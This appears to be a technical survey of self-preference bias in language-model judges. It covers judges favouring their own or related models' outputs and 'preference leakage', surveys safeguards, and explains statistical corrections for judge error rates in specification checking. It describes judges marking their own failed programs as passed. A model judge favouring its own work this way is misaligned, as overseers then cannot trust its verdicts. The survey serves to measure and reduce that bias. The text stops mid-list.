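In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made the best-known case that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They tested whether models could recognise their own news summaries and whether they preferred them, then fine-tuned models (trained them further on examples) to change how well they recognised their own text. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. This is better evidence than a correlation between models that weren't fine-tuned, although the extra training could also have changed how the models judged.

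Later studies found the same link. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each program they judged. When a judge said it had written one of its own programs, it marked failed tests as passed 1.88 times as often as it did for programs by unrelated models. When it didn't recognize its own program, the ratio was 0.72. But a judge may claim a program because the program looks good, in which case that impression explains both the claim and the lenient verdict.

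Recognition can't fully explain the bias. Li and colleagues found that judges favoured models trained on their text but identified those models' answers with 30% to 53% accuracy, about as well as guessing or worse. The family preference that Awuni and colleagues found must also have another cause if, as they say, no judge marked its own outputs.

### Hiding the names

The simplest safeguard is to hide which model wrote an answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this on 620 questions from practising doctors. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, without names and in random order. The measure of self-preference is

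average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author.

First place counts as 1, so a positive result means the author ranked the answer more favourably than the others did. The ranks in this table follow from the published win rates and differences.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the other seven gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
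| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5's figure looks moderate only because the other judges already put its answers near the top. It ranked itself first almost every time, so the difference could hardly have been larger. The average is slightly inflated, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. Correcting for this brings it down to about 1.07 places.

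Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the names visible. The bias was 1.15 places with names and 1.24 without them, so hiding the names did not reduce it. Perhaps some models correct slightly for partiality when they see their own name.

Hiding the names of the models that wrote the specifications won't make a biased judge fair, but a team should still do it because it takes almost no effort. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that authorship labels can push verdicts in either direction.

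Using the other model from the author's family as the judge wouldn't have helped much either. The two judges from each family placed that family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than the six judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues note that this average can't isolate family preference because it includes the author's own ranking, but we can separate the two effects by combining it with the average of 1.22 from the main measure. If the author ranks its answer a places higher than the six unrelated judges do, and the other model from its family ranks it b places higher than they do, then (a + b)/2 = 1.27. The main measure compares the author with all seven other judges, including the one from its family, so a − b/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives a ≈ 1.4 and b ≈ 1.2, so replacing the author with the other model from its family would have removed only about a sixth of the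 bias.

This family preference is much stronger than the small gaps in false acceptances on programming tests. The difference may come from the task, since ranking medical answers leaves more room for taste. Related judges may also have noticed real merit that other judges missed, which can't be ruled out because the study had no gold labels and doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. *Self- and Other-Labels* found that seven of its ten judges rated their own selections above other models', but it found no significant self-preference after adjusting for the selections' quality.

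### Rewording the answers

If a judge favours its own answers because it recognises their style, changing the style should weaken the preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a reason. A judge then compared its own answer with a rival's, with the two shown in both orders. Across about 6,700 cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the more a judge recognised its own answers, the more it preferred them (a correlation of 0.63).

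Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows the effect on four of the nine judges. The accuracy columns cover only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recognised its own answers before | Recognised its own answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
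| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Accuracy rose by three to seven points, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral Small had the lowest accuracy before the change and gained the most from it. It hardly ever recognised its own answers, so something other than recognition must explain most of its errors.

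Human raters saw no difference in quality on 500 examples, and judges that hadn't written the answers reacted less to the new words, so the changes did not simply make the answers worse. But a judge's own answer is often right, and weakening its preference for that answer then lowers accuracy. Over all questions with one right and one wrong answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, including DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest, which lost 2.8 points.

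Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer. Both answers now read as if the judge had written them, but its preference for its own wrong answer became stronger. They suggest that the judge, with no difference in style to go by, chose the answer it agreed with, which they call "shared belief".

To compare the effects of style and belief, they also swapped the two answers' explanations, so that the judge's chosen option came with the rival's explanation and vice versa. The three larger models became more likely to choose the correct option when it came with their own explanation, while the two smaller ones became more likely to stay with their original, wrong option. Both style and belief therefore affect the verdict, and their relative weight depends on the model.

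The experiment closest to specifications used short Python programs. A third model rewrote each program in a different style, and the researchers discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output changed. Llama 3.3 70B then judged more accurately in comparisons with five of six rival models, and Llama 3.1 70B in comparisons with three of six. But the samples are very small. The largest gain, from 23% to 55%, matches a change from 5 to 12 correct verdicts out of 22. In that comparison, the judge's ability to recognize its own programs hardly changed, so the new style may have helped for another reason, such as making the faulty program look less polished.

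A team can get some of this benefit without asking a model to rewrite the specifications. An automatic formatter can give them all the same layout, and a script can remove comments and standardise the names of helper functions. A model's paraphrase is riskier because it might drop a condition or add a missing one, and the judge would be judging a different specification.

### Text that the judge finds predictable

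A judge may also favour text that it finds familiar, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If the N words of a text have probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp[−(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N].

Text with lower perplexity is more predictable to the model. If the model gives each word a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, and text from a related model probably does too. A judge that favours predictable text could therefore prefer text from its own model family even if it never recognised the author.

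Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). As Ansari and colleagues summarize it, GPT-4 showed significant self-preference, and judges rated low-perplexity answers higher than people did.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explained the whole effect. For each of the nine open judges, they sorted the outputs of all twelve generators into four groups by perplexity and compared the judge's own outputs with others in the same group. If familiarity explained the whole effect, the ratio within a group would be about 1. In the lowest-perplexity group, it was 1.48 for programs and 1.03 for medical conversations.

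The result for programs suggests that familiarity is not the only cause. The medical result is weak evidence either way, because the nine judges' ratios already averaged about 1 before the sorting, leaving almost no self-preference to explain. The comparison is also rough, because a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones in their group. Few of a judge's own outputs fell in the less predictable groups, so the results for those groups are unreliable.

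Length could also make a judge favour certain text. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. But models favoured their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual, except in simulated conversations with patients, where they favoured them more. Shortening every draft is therefore not a reliable way to reduce self-preference, though the judge's instructions should still state that extra definitions earn no credit.

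### Preference leakage

A model trained on another model's text tends to inherit that model's preferences. If the older model or a related model then acts as the judge, it may overrate the newer model's answers, a bias that Li and colleagues call preference leakage.

To measure this, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions that hadn't been trained on instructions, because that training data might already have contained another model's text. The three original models then judged the trained copies, or "students", against each other.

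For a pair of judges and their two students, let W₁₁ be student 1's win rate under its own teacher and W̄₁ its average win rate under both judges, with W₂₂ and W̄₂ the same for student 2. The preference leakage score is

½ × [(W₁₁ − W̄₁)/W̄₁ + (W₂₂ − W̄₂)/W̄₂].

In one comparison, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure was 19.9% above their average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, which was 16.9% above the two judges' average for that student. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

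The score depended heavily on the pair of judges. Averaged over two sets of requests, it ranged from 16% to 28% for pairs that included Gemini, but from −0.1% to 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. Because the students' win rates add up to 100%, the score measures how far the judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is wrong. A check against human choices on 100 questions suggested that Gemini was the most biased and Llama the least.

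Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students.

| Relation of the training text's author to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's text, then wrote answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Trained on the judge's text, then wrote answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
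| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that the preference can pass through an intermediate model with little loss. The last two rows suggest that models related to the teacher cause less leakage than the teacher itself. But all five scores come from the pair with the strongest effect on Mistral students, so other pairs may show much less leakage.

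How the generator learned from the other model also matters. Training it on the other model's answers gave the score of 23.6%. Training it on the other model's choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2%, and putting four example answers in its prompt gave −2.7%. The score rose with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which the problem disappeared. So a few example specifications in a prompt are a smaller concern than thousands in the training data.

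The judges were poor at recognising their students, but the answers clearly carried traces of the teacher, since a small classifier could identify which of the three models it was with 82.4% accuracy. When another model removed the style of the answers, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead reduced it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes reduced the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that the style of the answers and the judge's later training affect self-preference.

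Li and colleagues compared several safeguards on pairs of answers that people had already judged, using GPT-4 as the judge. One answer in each pair came from a student model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, trained on text from OpenAI models. The bias here is the share of the student's losses, according to the human verdicts, that GPT-4 counted as wins, minus the share of its wins that GPT-4 counted as losses.

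| Safeguard | Remaining bias, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Applying one correction to all verdicts | 20.7 |
| Applying corrections estimated from similar examples | 7.3 |

Only the last made much difference, and it requires a separate set of examples to estimate the bias. The measure is the difference between two error rates, so it can fall to zero while the judge still makes many mistakes in both directions. Paraphrasing failed here, although removing style worked in the other experiment, which suggests that rewriting is not dependable. However, the two experiments used different judges and measures.

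The practical safeguard is to record which models wrote the generator's training data. This is easy if the team trained the generator itself, but the record for a commercial model will usually have gaps, and the team should then treat the judge's independence as unknown.

### Judges that mark tests they wrote

A model can also gain an advantage by writing the test. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of conversations about machine learning, medicine and finance. GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations in each pair and put one fault in one of them, such as a later reply that contradicts an earlier one. A judge got credit only if it correctly identified the better conversation, the turn containing the fault and the type of fault.

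GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges but fell to seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead. Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.979), and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but it differs from a judge choosing its own answer over another model's. The same model wrote both conversations, so favouring its own text couldn't help it choose between them. More likely, the model finds its own faults easier to spot, or classifies them as it did when writing them. The size of the change is uncertain because the second set had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first. The judges ranked third to ninth on the first set also had similar ratings, so a modest change in skill could move a judge several places.

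The same thing could happen to a team that asks a model to insert faults into good specifications and then uses those drafts to choose a judge. The model that inserted the faults would look better at finding them than it will be at finding the generator's own mistakes. A rubric or reference specification can cause a similar problem if the judge wrote it, because marking against it will confirm any misreading of the request that the judge made.

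A team should record the author of every draft, test item, rubric and reference. It can also have two unrelated models each write half the test items, then compare the judges on each half separately. If a judge does well only on the half it wrote, its total score is misleading.

### Order and separate questions

Some safeguards change the judging procedure instead of the text. Swapping the order of two answers is worth doing, but it addresses position bias, not self-preference. In the medical study, the average self-preference was still 1.22 places after correcting for the position of each answer.

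Having the judge mark each draft separately can reduce self-preference. On IFEval, a set of simple writing instructions, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they scored one answer or marked it against a rubric. Comparing answers directly may make it easier for the judge to recognize its own.

If a team must compare drafts, it can split the choice into separate questions. Yang and colleagues asked judges which of two answers was more relevant, more accurate, deeper, more logical and clearer. The answer that won at least three of the five questions won the comparison. The bias score fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at picking a clearly better answer.

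That average covers only the four judges the researchers selected for their high bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat's score fell by 69.9%, so if 31.5% is the simple average of the four reductions, the other three averaged about 19%. The score counts only choices that hold in both orders, so a method that made judges change their choice more often when the order was swapped would also reduce it, even if their preferences stayed the same.

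Judging each criterion in a separate call may increase self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more of it when the judge saw one criterion at a time than when it saw the whole rubric. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier to excuse a failure. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, whose judges considered all five qualities before the final verdict. A reasonable compromise is to put all the criteria in one prompt and require a separate verdict on each.

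In HealthBench, self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe faults, where an answer loses points for meeting them, than on criteria that describe something the answer should do. It was also stronger on subjective criteria such as communication, and comparatively low on whether the answer followed instructions. A specification rubric should therefore state checkable requirements, such as "the postcondition rules out every earlier occurrence of k", and avoid asking whether the draft is elegant or thorough.

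### Reasoning before the verdict

Having the judge reason reduced self-preference bias slightly in Li and colleagues' comparison of safeguards, and Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. But Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes increased the bias slightly.

Pombal and colleagues varied how much the judges reasoned on IFEval. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.71 with low effort, 1.48 with medium and 1.60 with high, but the intervals are too wide to show a trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 with high effort, and its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. Its ratio may have risen without any increase in favouritism, if reasoning helped Sonnet catch other models' failures more than its own.

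Reasoning seems most useful when it gives the judge something to check. For example, working out what a specification does with the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 can reveal a missing condition, while explaining in general terms why the draft looks faithful may only give the judge more reasons to approve it. The instructions should therefore ask the judge to work through specific cases, not just to reason more.

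### Changing the judge's activations

Researchers can also try to reduce self-preference by changing the judge's activations, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text as it reads and writes. They look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with self-preference, then add or subtract it while the model judges. In an earlier paper, *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Roytburg and colleagues used this method, called activation steering, to suppress self-preference.

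It is difficult to remove a judge's unjustified preferences for its own answers while keeping the justified ones. According to Mahbub and Feng, steering also reversed roughly half of the decisions in which a judge had correctly preferred its own answer. They were comparing steering with their own method, so they had an interest in the result, but the risk is plausible because a judge may represent "this is mine" and "I think this is right" in similar ways. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges. For now, it is a research method, and a team checking specifications should not rely on it as a safeguard.

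### A protocol for judging a specification

No study has tested the following steps as a complete procedure. They combine the best-supported safeguards and put the checks that take the least effort early.

1. Record which models wrote the draft, the rubric, the reference specification and the test items, and what the developer discloses about the generator's training data. If two judges are about equally accurate, choose the one with fewer links to these materials.
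2. Compile the draft and run any tests that exist. Return failures to the generator without asking the judge.
3. Remove model names, comments and the generator's explanations. Apply the same automatic formatter to every draft, then run the tests again to make sure that nothing has changed.
4. Give the judge the user's original request without the draft. Ask it for valid and invalid inputs, and for right and wrong outputs. For the sorted list, it should produce a case with repeated entries and say that only the first matching position is right. A person should check any case that the request leaves unclear.
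5. Show the judge one draft, with all the criteria in the same prompt. For each criterion, ask whether the draft allows anything that the request forbids, and whether it forbids anything that the request allows.
6. Run the cases from step 4 on the draft. If the judge rejects the draft, require a specific input or output that the draft handles wrongly, and run that too. Send the draft to a person if the judge can't supply one.
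7. If several drafts pass and the team needs only one, compare them in both orders and treat a reversed choice as a tie.
8. Have a person label a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected drafts. Take a new sample whenever the generator, the judge or the instructions change.

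## Correcting the scores and reporting them

A team can also use the labels from the last step of that protocol to correct the judge's pass rate, which is usually too high or too low. The labels show how often the judge errs in each direction, and the team can use those error rates to work back to the true pass rate.

Sensitivity is the share of faithful drafts that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unfaithful drafts that it rejects. In these terms, the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate is

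observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

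When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own drafts in Verus-SpecGym, it passed 68.1% of them, with a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 74.3%. With an extra digit to avoid rounding errors, the correction is

(0.6812 + 0.7435 − 1) / (0.9226 + 0.7435 − 1) = 0.4247 / 0.6661 = 0.638.

This matches the 63.8% that passed the tests, but only because the same 527 drafts supplied the error rates, so the match checks the arithmetic but not the method. In real use, the team estimates the error rates from a labelled sample and applies them to unlabelled drafts.

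The table shows what the same judge would report for other generators if its error rates stayed the same.

| Drafts that are faithful | Drafts the judge passes | Passed drafts that are faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42% | 55% |
| 50% | 59% | 78% |
| 63.8% | 68% | 86% |
| 95% | 89% | 99% |

For the much weaker generator in the first row, little more than half of the accepted drafts would be faithful. When fewer than about 77% of a generator's drafts are faithful, false acceptances outnumber wrongful rejections, so the judge's scores overstate the generator's quality. Above that rate, the scores understate it.

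### Why each generator needs its own error rates

Lee and colleagues show that a judge's error rates can be measured once and used for every generator, even if the share of faulty drafts changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether a draft is right. A judge that favours one generator does not meet this condition, because its errors also depend on which generator wrote the draft.

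Suppose that 60% of the drafts from each of two generators are faithful, and that one generator is related to the judge. The judge wrongly rejects 8% of faithful drafts from both, but it accepts 25% of the unrelated generator's faulty drafts and 35% of the related generator's. It therefore passes 65.2% of the unrelated generator's drafts and 69.2% of the related generator's, a false lead of 4 points. If the team corrects both figures with the unrelated generator's error rates, it gets 60% and 66%, which widens the false lead to 6 points. Correcting the related generator's figure with its own error rates gives 60%.

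The false lead grows because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts faithful and faulty drafts equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J for two judges marking MMLU-Pro answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers | Difference |
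|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 |

In biology, the Gemma judge was much worse at marking answers from Gemma 3, its smaller relative, than answers from Qwen. Mistral Large, which is unrelated to both, had nearly the same problem, so most of the difference seems to come from Gemma 3's biology answers being harder to mark rather than from family preference. A team would therefore need separate error rates for the two generators even with an unrelated judge.

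In biology, correcting both generators' scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the worse generator was better. In mathematics, the two generators were only 0.3 points apart, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put the worse one ahead by 4.6 points. In Fiedler's simulations, the true difference was 5 points, and J was 0.3 for one generator and 0.6 for the other. The shared correction estimated that difference less accurately than no correction did.

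Fiedler recommends checking J for each generator, with a confidence interval for the difference, before sharing error rates. A small labelled sample will nearly always produce an interval that includes zero, so such an interval isn't enough to justify sharing. The check also needs labels for both generators, so sharing can save labels only in later rounds.

Error rates can also differ within one generator's work. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate in Verus-SpecGym fell from 73% on the easiest problems to 27% on some of the hardest. If a judge also misses more errors on hard problems, labels from easy ones will make it look more reliable than it is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and has a version that lets them vary between groups of outputs. A team that can label enough drafts at each level of difficulty can use a simpler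 method and correct each level separately.

A team with no labels for a new generator can still report a range for the share of faithful drafts. Even a wide range is more honest than reporting the pass rate alone. If the team believes that the judge accepts between 20% and 35% of faulty drafts and rejects between 5% and 10% of faithful ones, a pass rate of 68.1% is consistent with 55% to 69% of drafts being faithful.

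### How many labels a correction needs

A corrected rate is uncertain because the team has seen only some of the generator's drafts and has only estimated the judge's error rates. Let p be the observed pass rate over n drafts, s the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. If the labelled sample has k₁ faithful drafts and k₀ faulty ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

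[p(1 − p)/n + s²·q₁(1 − q₁)/k₁ + (1 − s)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/k₀] / J².

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues adjust slightly for small samples and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. Running the judge on more drafts is an easy way to shrink the first term, but shrinking the other two requires more labels.

In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That case is unusually favourable because the judge passes 30% of the outputs and also has a false-acceptance rate of 30%, so the corrected rate is zero and the lower half of the interval disappears. With the error rates from Verus-SpecGym, a team would need about 400 randomly chosen labels.

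By the same calculation, the corrected rate has an uncertainty of ±7.0 points with 200 random labels and unlimited judge verdicts. If the team ignored the judge and counted the faithful drafts among the 200, the uncertainty would be ±6.7 points. The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the generator.

The correction is still appropriate when the labelled drafts aren't a random sample, for instance because the team included extra faulty ones to measure specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and then choosing the mix that narrows the interval most. This is easy if tests have already sorted the drafts. Without tests, looking for faulty drafts only among the judge's rejections would make the specificity look too high, because it leaves out the faulty drafts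 that the judge accepted.

A team that samples accepted and rejected drafts separately should use a different calculation to estimate the share of all drafts that are faithful. It multiplies the faithful share of accepted drafts by the pass rate, multiplies the faithful share of rejected drafts by the rejection rate, and adds the results. For Verus-SpecGym, this is 0.864 × 0.681 + 0.155 × 0.319 = 0.638. The two faithful shares depend on how good the generator is, so they can't be reused for a different generator.

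### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses both kinds of information. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judge's pass rate on the unlabelled drafts + average of (gold label − judge's verdict) on the labelled drafts,

where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose a team labels 200 random drafts and finds 66% faithful. The judge passed 71% of those 200 but only 68% of several thousand others. It is therefore 5 points too generous, and the estimate is 68 − 5 = 63%.

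The correction can also be seen as an adjustment to the gold labels' average of 66%. The judge's pass rate was 3 points higher on the labelled drafts than on the rest, which suggests that the labelled drafts were slightly better than usual and that 66% should come down. How far it should come down depends on how informative the judge's verdicts are. A refined version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the 3-point difference by a weight chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. With the error rates from Verus-SpecGym, the weight is about 0.71 and the estimate becomes 66 − 0.71 × 3 = 63.9%. If the verdicts are useless, the weight is zero and the estimate is the gold labels' average.

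This table gives the approximate number of random labels needed for an interval 10 points wide, assuming the Verus-SpecGym error rates and unlimited verdicts.

| Method | Generator with 25% faithful | Generator with 63.8% faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 290 | 360 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 560 | 400 |
| PPI++ | 190 | 190 |

Fiedler also found that PPI++ was the more stable method when J was low. PPI++ mainly requires that the labels come from a random sample of the same generator's drafts. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the labelled set differs from the drafts being measured, whereas the older correction can handle a change in the share of faulty drafts.

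Adding human labels can also reduce error more than adding judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, used human-labelled datasets to fit a regression that corrects for judges' errors. With five datasets, the largest error in its estimates fell to 1.2%, about half that of the best panel of 14 models.

### The most that a judge can save

In the table, PPI++ needs a little over half as many labels as the gold-only method for the better generator. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the saving is limited. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels, no unbiased method can make each random label worth more than

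1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many verdicts the judge supplies. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the gold labels on at least 50% of outputs but no more often than the generator is right. Such a judge can at best halve the number of gold labels.

For example, suppose a generator gets 90 of 100 drafts right and the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts. If the judge catches every faulty draft, its 10 mistakes are all rejections of correct drafts, so half of its 20 rejections are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8. A judge that accepts everything also gives 10 wrong verdicts, but it saves no labels. The theorem covers every mixture of errors between these two cases.

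The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the generator. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the generator, with ε no greater than 1, the maximum saving in labels rises to a factor of 2/ε. A stronger model that checks a weaker model's specifications with a quarter of its error rate could therefore, in principle, cut the number of labels needed by a factor of eight.

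Real savings can be much smaller than the maximum. In Verus-SpecGym, the same model wrote and judged the drafts, but it was more accurate at judging them. The judge was wrong about 75 drafts and the generator had failed on 191, so ε is 0.39 and the maximum is 5.1. The actual correlation gives a factor of only 1.9. For the hypothetical generator with 25% faithful drafts, the maximum rises to 7.1 but the actual factor falls to 1.5, because the judge accepts so many faulty drafts that its approval is weak evidence that a draft is faithful. To save 90% of the labels on that generator, a judge would need error rates of about 2% on both faithful and faulty drafts.

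Dorner and colleagues found the same in experiments. On MMLU, the saving stayed below a factor of two in nearly every combination of judge and generator, even when GPT-4 evaluated the weaker Llama 3 70B. It exceeded two only when the best models of the time evaluated Llama 2 7B. These judges answered the questions themselves, and their answers were used as the key. They never read the generator's answers, so a judge that works through a specification might do better. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving a little, to slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B.

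High agreement can't replace the labels either. If a team knows only that a judge agrees with the gold labels on a share r of each generator's drafts, the judge could overstate or understate a generator's score by as much as 1 − r. The team can be sure of ranking two generators correctly only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At the 85.8% agreement in Verus-SpecGym, that gap is about 28 percentage points.

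All of this concerns measuring how good a generator is. A judge that catches 142 of 191 faulty drafts is still very useful for finding drafts to fix, even if it saves the team few labels when reporting a pass rate.

### Adjusting for favouritism in CAREBench

Some evaluations have to use judges that are also being evaluated. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to 500 requests that involve risks to children, such as an adult asking for help to win a child's trust. Three of the seven, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, also served as judges and scored each response from 1 to 5 for risk. A weighted average of their scores, with Opus carrying 70% of the weight, determined whether the response was acceptable.

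To check for favouritism, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,489 individual verdicts:

log-odds of "unacceptable" = constant + β·(same family) + a term for the model that responded + a term for the judge.

The last two terms account for differences in models' response quality and judges' strictness. The estimated β was −0.350, which multiplies the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by 0.70. A judge that would flag 30% of comparable responses from other models would flag about 23% of those from its own family.

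The "same family" term probably measures strict self-preference, meaning a judge's preference for its own responses. The published coefficients cover five responding models, and the only responses from a judge's family among these are the judge's own. The analysis seems to have included only these five, because 500 requests, five models and three judges make 7,500 verdicts, which is close to the number analysed.

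The adjustment did not change the ranking. Relative to Opus 4.6, the coefficients were 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.95 for Grok 4.1, 1.03 for Kimi K2 and 1.83 for GPT-5.4. Opus's lead is fairly safe because it is more than twice the estimated favouritism, but Gemini, Grok and Kimi are only about 0.1 apart, so their order is uncertain. The regression assumes that all three judges favour themselves equally, although Opus's favouritism would affect the final scores most.

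The regression contains no human labels, so it can't separate favouritism from a merit that only one judge detects. It also doesn't correct errors that the judges share. In a separate comparison with human labels, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that the panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.55, compared with 0.52). A team checking specifications could also add a same-family term, but it should include gold labels in the regression wherever it has them.

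### Google's advice on auditing a judge

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing model judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), the guidance has three parts: testing whether the judge gives the same output the same score each time, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and using more than one judge.

Google warns that a lenient judge can look accurate when most test items are valid, and recommends measures of agreement that correct for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges from nine providers, makes the same criticism. It found that people usually validate judges by raw agreement, which overstates how well a judge can tell good outputs from bad.

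Cohen's kappa, one such measure, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. In Verus-SpecGym, a judge that passed 68.1% of drafts at random would have agreed with the tests on 55% of them, so kappa is (0.858 − 0.550) / (1 − 0.550) = 0.68. A judge that accepts everything scores zero. Because kappa is a single figure, it can't replace the two error rates needed to correct a pass rate.

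The other two parts need more caution. Repeating a verdict reveals an unstable judge or an ambiguous rubric, but it doesn't catch a mistake the judge makes every time. Google also suggests that agreement between two models can help teams notice deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. Disagreement is a useful warning, but judges from different developers share so many errors that their agreement is only weak evidence that the evaluations are sound. Google suggests giving each criterion to a separate evaluator so that polished writing doesn't raise unrelated scores, but this may slightly increase self-preference, as Pombal and colleagues found.

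### What a report should disclose

Small choices in how a success rate is calculated can change it by more than any bias in the judge. In Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate was 63.8% counting only the drafts that compiled and 57.8% counting all drafts. The rate for all drafts was similar across three full runs (57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%), but the model got 75.6% of the problems right at least once and only 34.8% right every time.

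*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, is a good example of candid reporting. It states that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases and that a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. It also discloses that each pass rate came from a single run and that every agent and judge came from one model family, so readers can see that the judge's agreement with the labels is partly agreement between related models.

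A report on judged specifications should give:

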